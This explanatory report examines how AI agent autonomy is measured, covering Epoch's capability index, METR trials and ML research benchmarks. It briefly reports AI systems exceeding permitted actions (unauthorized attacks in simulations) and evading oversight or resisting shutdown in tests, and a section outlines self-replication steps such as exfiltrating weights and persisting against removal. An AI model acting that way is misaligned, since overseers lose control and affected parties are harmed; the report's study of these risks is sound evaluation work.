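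In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. Later, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, still below the standard for Epoch's staff.

Partial scores are a poor guide to when agents will be able to automate a task. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements. An agent with a 65% chance of meeting each one will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, that rises to 14%, and at 95%, to about 60%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how steady improvement could make little practical difference for years and then quickly make a large one.

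Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, from its test. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates this step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready, and the average score will understate progress. Anyone following the results should also count the removed tasks.

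## Whether general autonomy can be measured as one thing

Naam's comparison works only if Epoch's index and METR's time horizon measure much the same ability. Forecasters who treat either number as a sign of general autonomy also assume that this ability lets an agent work alone in settings nobody has prepared. Social scientists would call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures.

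### What a test of autonomy would have to show

No single result can establish construct validity, so researchers look for several kinds of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies the standard kinds to tests of agents. Suppose a company says its test measures how well an agent can run a small online shop by itself.

- The test has content validity if it covers the whole job. It lacks this if the agent sets prices but never has to deal with a supplier who fails to deliver.
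- It has predictive validity if agents with higher scores go on to run real shops better.
- It has convergent validity if it ranks agents in much the same order as other tests of running a business, including tests with a different format.
- It has discriminant validity if it agrees less well with tests of something else, such as a quiz on commercial law. If the quiz gives the same ranking, the shop test may just be measuring general knowledge.

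Public benchmarks have large gaps in what they test. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis must have missed some specialist tests, since AISI has a benchmark for self-replication, but such tests are rare.

It is also uncertain how well benchmark scores predict real-world performance. Many tests use a language model to play the customer, and Caban describes a study that compared these simulated customers with real people. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. With simulated customers, agents' scores were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. Epoch's index did not predict how much better Claude Fable 5.2 would do than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work.

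The evidence on convergence looks better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, used the index's capability scores to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). But scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, also predicted the horizons, with an R² of 0.75, while scores on SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. The comparison covers few models, and newer ones tend to do better at everything. Still, the GPQA Diamond result casts some doubt on the view that time horizons measure something special about working alone.

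*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a similar overlap. A combined score from knowledge tests correlated with how often agents succeeded at tasks, but not consistently with how safely they behaved.

Benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they share a format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Knowledge tests agreed with reasoning tests about as well as with one another. A shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. These were all single-turn tests, so the result may not apply to agents. But most agent benchmarks rely on automatic grading, and their agreement would be more convincing if it also held for work that people grade.

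### Four ways to define autonomy

People agree on what running a shop involves, but not on what autonomy is, or even what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed procedure all night without help fits OpenAI's description better than Anthropic's.

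Safety researchers have often defined autonomy by a list of dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent can acquire money and computers, copy itself and keep the copies running. These abilities are close to the outcome the researchers fear, and each is fairly concrete. But an agent might have all of them and still be unable to run a research project.

A second approach measures independence from the user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars:

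| Level | What the system does alone | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 | One automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2 | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over |
| A.3 | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees it in other circumstances |
| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

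The agents that translated Bun were probably at level A.2 or A.3, because Sumner supervised them closely. In METR's tests, the same model would have worked unsupervised. The level therefore depends on how people use a model as much as on the model itself.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains an older definition from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of what it observes and learns. By a similar standard, Google's operating system is weaker evidence of autonomy because its prompt was so long.

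Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, alongside efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A self-driving taxi, for example, has a lot of autonomy but very little generality. They suggest using the time people need for an agent's tasks as a rough measure of goal complexity, citing Kwa and colleagues' work at METR. In their scheme, METR's chart is mainly about goal complexity, and an agent could have a long time horizon even if a person approves every step.

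A profile measures different properties separately, but it doesn't show which of two agents is more autonomous overall if each scores higher on a different dimension. Researchers also disagree about which dimensions to use. Lassiter and Bent use five, which include learning and the ability to stay consistent over time but not generality. The fourth approach, a single capability score, omits this detail but lets researchers rank agents and track a trend.

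### Why self-replication became less central

*RepliBench*, AISI's test of self-replication, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) out of a secured system, setting up the copy on other computers, and staying there for a long time. The first five models tested could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves, and get weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. They posed no credible threat at the time but were improving rapidly.

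A model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate by itself. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every task separately can replicate, because the model may be unable to combine them. The test is therefore useful for ruling out this danger while models are weak, but much less informative once they start to pass.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole process at once and reports that existing systems completed it. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result. Copying a model to a computer that an experimenter has prepared is far easier than renting a computer under a false identity and keeping the copy running when its owner wants to remove it. Later in 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still found progress only in controlled, simplified environments.

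Anthropic's policy on self-replication has changed too. According to the website Live in the Future, self-replication once triggered the company's second-strictest safety tier. By late 2024 it had become a checkpoint, which did not automatically raise safety requirements, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped it from that tier's thresholds.

The limits of the tests probably explain part of this change. A test of whether a model can replicate itself has a yes-or-no result, so it gives little warning of when a model will be able to, whereas a time horizon can show a trend years in advance. The ability to do AI research also matters even if no model ever escapes. A company can already run thousands of copies of its own model, and if those copies speed up research, models could gain every other dangerous ability sooner.

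But a time horizon is a poor substitute for a replication test. METR's tasks don't require an agent to get past an identity check, earn money or hide from a system administrator. An agent could have a horizon of a month and still fail at all three, or succeed at them with a much shorter horizon.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known single score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average wouldn't work, because companies and testers run each model on only some of the benchmarks, and a model tested only on easy ones would rank highest. The dataset in Ho and colleagues' paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

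The index therefore estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. METR uses the same S-shaped curve but bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

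Suppose model A has taken an easy test and a medium one, and model B has taken the medium test and a hard one. The medium test has a slope of 0.1, and A scores 27% on it while B scores 73%. Since σ(−1) is 0.27 and σ(1) is 0.73, A is 10 points below the test's difficulty and B is 10 points above it. The models are therefore 20 points apart, and their scores on the easy and hard tests help place those tests on the same scale. Epoch's software does this for all the models and benchmarks at once.

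How quickly scores rise with the index varies a good deal between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult by this method, but a model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The scores determine only relative positions. Adding 50 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index came out, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon.

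### Whether one ability explains the scores

A single number can summarize many tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, and they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one common factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

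In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a general factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. The figure for human intelligence tests is usually 40% to 60%. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models. They chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, so even in their data the general factor did not explain all the variation in scores.

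None of Krakauer's five benchmarks involves long, independent work. When Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed a broader set that included agent tasks, the main factor explained only about half of the variation in scores. Models scored high on a second factor if they were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch named this factor "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's.

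The second factor was only borderline significant, but it matters for autonomy. The benchmarks that most supported it were a simulated company, two tests of operating a computer and a factory-building game, all of which require many steps. If long, independent work depends on a separate ability, one would expect it to show up in these benchmarks, and a single score would mostly average it out. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work fits this pattern, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

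The main factor also has more than one possible explanation. Epoch contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability makes a model better at everything, with a "contingent" one, where the skills are unrelated but companies work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch considers the second factor slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on practice environments for particular industries also suggests a contingent world.

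The passage of time can also create a common factor, because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything. In the same way, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by comparing each model with the trend for its release date. The common factor still explained 77% of the variation, so time accounts for some of the correlation but not most of it. This result doesn't settle the choice between Epoch's two worlds, because a richer company could be ahead of the trend on every benchmark by working on each one separately.

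Krakauer also reports that the common factor weakened as companies began to build specialized reasoning models. It explained 92% of the variation in 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after September 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, which is too few to establish a decline.

Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task they have not been trained for, and checking whether the general factor still predicts their scores. Outsiders would struggle to do this because they don't know what is in the training data. If the general factor depends on what companies choose to train for, benchmark scores could keep rising as long as companies kept paying for that training, but a high index would be little evidence of how well a model could work autonomously on tasks nobody had trained it to do.

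### What the points on the scale mean

Even if a common factor is real, the size of each point on the index depends on the curve Epoch chose. On a test with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 73% corresponds to 10 points on the index, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. The scores don't show that these are equal gains in ability. A curve with a different shape could fit the scores about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order while changing the distances between them.

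Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. For example, if the index rises five points every four months, and five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. The same progress would appear as a straight line on a chart of the index and as an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon.

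This makes claims of acceleration harder to judge. Ho and colleagues found that the index's rate of growth nearly doubled in spring 2024, which seems to support the acceleration in METR's data. But when they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Both measures could also be distorted in the same way, since newer tests contain more of the multi-step mathematics and coding that recent models do best. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them.

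### Ability, propensity and permission

Time horizons and index scores are meant to measure ability. An agent's behavior in practice also depends on its propensity (what it tends to do when it has a choice) and its permissions (which tools and accounts people give it and when it has to ask for approval).

An agent's inclination to act dangerously has to be tested separately from its ability to do so. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists RepliBench, which tests whether agents can replicate, alongside PropensityBench, which uses 5,874 scenarios to test whether they are inclined to take dangerous actions. AgentMisalignment tests for behavior such as avoiding oversight and resisting shutdown, and more capable agents misbehaved more on it on average. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks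 on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A model's tendencies can also hide its ability. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped work long before its time was up, so its result reflected what it tended to do, and it might have achieved more if it had continued. Similarly, an agent that never tries to copy itself during a test may still be able to do so.

An agent's permissions depend mostly on the people who run it. OpenAI's count of tasks completed without human intervention may mix permission with ability, since a person might step in either because the agent made a mistake or because company rules require approval. METR avoids this problem by letting agents work alone in a test environment, but its results can't show how much freedom agents have in real jobs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings.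 A financial agent that may only recommend trades has far less power than one that can make them, even if both run on the same model and have the same time horizon.

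## What trials of AI coding assistance show

Most programmers who use an agent decide what to build, give the agent instructions and check the result. Trials of AI coding assistance measure uplift, the change that access to AI makes to people's output or speed. Some trials use real projects with strict standards, so they can test whether high benchmark scores lead to useful work. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers worked more slowly with AI.

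### METR's trial of early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they already knew. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, then predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

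The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use any AI tool or none on 136 of the tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers reported their own times and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

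Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off than the developers', with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers' time predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6). They could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time they needed.

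Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- **Too much confidence in AI.** Developers could have turned the AI off whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was helping.
- **Familiarity with the code.** AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best.
- **Large, complex projects.** Developers said the AI sometimes made stray changes in other parts of the code, which they had to find and remove.
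- **Unreliable output.** They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and did it by hand.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** A developer might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because old data depend on it, but the AI did not.

The screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work and 4% waiting for the AI, and they spent time writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often.

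A common objection is that the developers lacked practice, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Much longer experience might still help. Developers may also have done more on the tasks with AI, because they wrote 47% more code per hour they had predicted the tasks would take. The evidence is mixed, since developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others.

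The sample and the tasks limit how far the result applies. The trial had only sixteen developers, and people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join. METR asked for tasks of at most two hours, in old projects with high standards. Becker and colleagues do not claim that their developers represent most programmers, and they say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

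### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
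| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The results suggest that AI had started to save time, but both of the later intervals include no effect. The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned by coin toss to be done without AI.

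Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves an hour and a half on three of them and nothing on the rest. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.5, or by 22.5%. If the developer withheld those three tasks from the trial, the trial would show no saving.

For this reason, METR (2026) thinks its figures probably understate the speed-up, and calls them only very weak evidence of its size. Lower pay may also explain some of the reluctance to work without AI, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favored AI, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with METR's overall figure of 6%.

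Agents that work by themselves for long stretches also make task times harder to measure. Some developers started an agent on a task and did something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long the task had taken.

METR has considered several new designs, but each has drawbacks. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing their tasks, but those tasks would be less like their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI on every task or none would also stop them from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment harder. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment.

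### Time saved and value gained

METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method that needs no control group. It collected 5,305 records of work with Claude Code from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR then divided that estimate by the time the staff had spent, which it estimated by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed a message.

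The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. In a check of 34 cases, the language model usually gave longer time estimates than people did. The records also leave out work the staff did without Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

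Some of the work also had little value. Without AI, a staff member would not have done three and a half of the eight pull requests (proposed code changes) in one sample. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because AI has made them take little effort.

A note from METR (2026) explains how doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up affects measurements of uplift. Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for each pull request, the same work takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33%. If the engineer then uses the two free hours for four more pull requests, the full day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%.

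Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the gain measured on the old mix of tasks and the gain measured on the new one. The range is much wider when AI greatly speeds up one kind of work. For example, if a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% on the old mix and 200% on the new one.

People's own estimates tend to describe their new mix of work. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the 2025 trial had been. Seven respondents gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about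 value. Two of them had public output that METR could check, and METR concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The 2025 trial can't be used to correct these answers, because the tools and how people use them have changed. But it shows that even experienced people can get the direction of the effect wrong.

### How checking uses up the time saved

An agent can succeed at long tasks by itself and still save its user little time. Suppose a programmer has a task that takes four hours by hand, and an agent succeeds at such tasks half the time. Writing the instructions takes 20 minutes, waiting takes 10, and checking the result takes an hour. If the agent fails, the programmer throws the work away and does the task by hand. The expected time in minutes is

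20 + 10 + 60 + 0.5 × 240 = 210

The programmer saves only half an hour, or 12.5%. More generally, the expected time is s + w + c + (1 − p)r, where s is the time spent on instructions, w on waiting, c on checking and r on repairing or redoing failed work, and p is the agent's chance of success. Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

| Case | Expected time | Change from 240 minutes |
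|---|---|---|
| As above | 210 minutes | 12.5% shorter |
| Checking takes 2 hours | 270 minutes | 12.5% longer |
| Checking takes 5 minutes | 155 minutes | 35% shorter |
| Agent succeeds 80% of the time | 138 minutes | 43% shorter |
| Agent always succeeds, but the programmer still checks | 90 minutes | 63% shorter |

The same agent also saves less time for a programmer who works faster. Someone who has maintained the code for years might do the same task in one hour. Even if checking then takes only 15 minutes, the expected time with the agent is 20 + 10 + 15 + 30 = 75 minutes, 25% longer than doing it by hand.

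Real failures can do less harm than this if the programmer can repair the agent's work instead of starting again, and much more if the programmer doesn't notice them.

A programmer who runs several agents at once doesn't have to wait for each one, but still has to check their work. With the original numbers, each task takes 80 minutes of the programmer's attention, so the programmer can get through six in an eight-hour day. If three succeed and the programmer discards the rest, the day produces 12 hours' worth of work. If checking took five minutes per task, the programmer could get through about 19 tasks, and the half that succeeded would amount to about 38 hours' worth of work.

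METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as it is when they look for security flaws or make a program faster. This helps explain why agents do so well on projects that come with good tests, such as the translation of Bun.

Checking agents' work could remain the main constraint even if agents become much better. Kwa (2026) ran a two-hour role-playing exercise in which three METR researchers pretended to have agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, roughly 17 times the best horizon in February 2026. Most participants guessed that they would work three to five times as fast with such agents. If a 17-fold increase in the horizon triples the speed of work, each doubling of the horizon adds only about 31%. These are guesses from a game, but the participants described a plausible problem. They spent their time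 understanding or checking results, and one was fully occupied on the game's second day with working out what his colleagues' agents had built.

Heavy use of AI may also make people worse at checking code. In a randomized trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI help lowered comprehension scores, except when people used it for explanations. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. Programmers who understand their code less will probably take longer to find mistakes in it.

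### Trials and output in companies

Trials with simpler tasks or different measures have usually found gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers were told to build a basic web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed, were 56% faster than those without it. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and that the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

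Three later field experiments in companies covered 4,867 developers. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that those with AI completed 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained more. By contrast, a study in *Science* found that only experienced programmers benefited, and that AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

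An average of such results would mean little, because the studies measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 productivity-related measures across the studies it reviewed, while a single study typically used five. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 14 suitable studies of productivity, ten of them randomized, and their designs varied substantially.

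Two studies from 2026 cover newer agents and far more people than METR's trials, but neither is randomized. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

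AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used developers whose AI use didn't change to account for other trends at the company. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with further use. The models also improved over those months, and the study couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of practice. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, and the 18% figure was not statistically significant, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

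The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, not significantly different from zero. This fits METR's finding that AI was least useful in large, mature projects.

Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but this measure can miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The researchers consider the company an unusually favorable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

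Agents may not be the only reason code review has become less careful. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers on projects that had adopted agents. Reviews on those projects became faster and less detailed, but so did reviews on projects without agents.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, to see whether more code leads to more finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Tools that complete code as people type raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to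 180%.

But the developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install. The study also found more new apps in app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. Some of the extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, since each one could contain more improvements than before.

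Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows what that means:

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code, H is the human effort in the later steps, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only for illustration. If the amount of code rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%, compared with 26% if the amount of code were unlimited.

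Data from inside companies show a similar bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that agents raised coding productivity across 718 firms but that the gains did not fully reach software output. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. Review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage*, a French press account of what appears to be the same study.

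### What assistance trials can show about autonomy

How much an AI tool speeds up developers is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone. The version of Copilot in the 2023 trial only suggested code and could not complete a project by itself, yet its users were 56% faster. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had agents and were slower. The difference came largely from the tasks and the people, so neither a slowdown nor a speed-up in such a trial can show whether agents are autonomous.

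The slowdown METR measured is also compatible with its time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the tasks in the trial took two hours on average for people who knew the code well. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, the model should succeed at about 35% of two-hour tasks. The expected rate is lower still because METR's scale is based on how long tasks take newcomers, who would have needed more than two hours. Such an agent could easily slow an expert down, given the time spent prompting it, checking its work and fixing its mistakes.

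Trials provide evidence that benchmarks can't, because a developer who accepts an agent's work has to live with the result. The work must therefore meet standards that nobody has turned into an automatic test. A small gain can also show that agents can't yet do a kind of work reliably enough to go unchecked. If they could, people who were free to delegate that work would spend little time on it beyond writing the instructions. The developers in METR's first trial still spent hours on their tasks, so the tools of early 2025 had clearly not reached that level of reliability on mature projects. There is no equally good evidence for the agents of late 2026, because METR's follow-up tested the tools of late 2025 and He and colleagues' data end in April 2026.

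The output studies are harder to interpret because output also depends on what companies let agents do. The company in He and colleagues' study let AI take over more of the reviewing, which could have raised output even if the agents had not improved.

A more direct test would have agents attempt the same tasks alone and let the projects' maintainers judge the results, as METR's merge study did with SWE-bench patches. Becker and colleagues reported early results of this kind from several of the projects in their 2025 trial. Agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so the developers would still have had to finish the work.

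## Whether machine-learning benchmarks foretell automated AI research

Much of the software that AI companies write goes into building their next models. If agents could do AI research without people, progress would no longer depend on how many researchers a company can hire. Several groups have built benchmarks from machine-learning work, partly for early warning of such automation. The best agents have since caught up with experts on some of this work. METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed at Anthropic, but AI there still mostly helps people rather than working alone.

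### MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 old contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Engineers picked the contests by hand from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025). A contest might supply thousands of labelled photographs and ask for a program that labels new ones. An agent has 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions. A program then scores them and compares the score with the contest's public leaderboard.

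The best of the first agents, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the Kaggle contests. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) presented a system that beat every system it was compared with on every measure. But a leaderboard is only a rough human baseline. Anyone can enter a Kaggle contest, so an agent that beats most entrants isn't necessarily better than most researchers. Medal winners may also have spent weeks on a contest rather than a day.

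*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the source of the scrambled language model in METR's suite, compares agents with experts more directly. On each of its seven problems, the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Sixty-one experts attempted the same problems for eight hours at a time. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the people scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they found the easy improvements first. People gained more from extra time.

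*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. The papers' authors helped break the work into 8,316 items, or about 416 per paper. The grader marks each item as passed or failed and combines the results using weights. For example, if a paper has a main experiment with a weight of 2 and a smaller one with a weight of 1, an agent that passes three quarters of the main experiment and none of the smaller one scores (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0)/3, or 50%.

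The top score on PaperBench was initially 21.0%, by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doctoral-level machine-learning researchers did better on the papers they tried. As on RE-Bench, extra time did little to help the agents. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports that the standard PaperBench agents hardly improved after the first hour.

These early results are badly out of date. Opus 4.6 did so well on a few of RE-Bench's optimization problems that its scores on them noticeably lengthened its overall time horizon. In a similar internal test, Anthropic has each new model try to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate by August 2026.

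### Choosing experiments

These benchmarks leave a lot of research untested. Someone else has already chosen the question and a way to score the answer, and the experiments are small. A researcher at a company may have ten promising ideas but only enough computing power to test two, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The researcher also has to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, a judgment GPT-6 Astra got wrong in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI.

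Researchers call the ability to make these decisions well "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the part of it that involves designing experiments for a fixed problem and drawing conclusions from the results. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so the first model gains nothing from being a better programmer. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one graphics chip or five days have passed.

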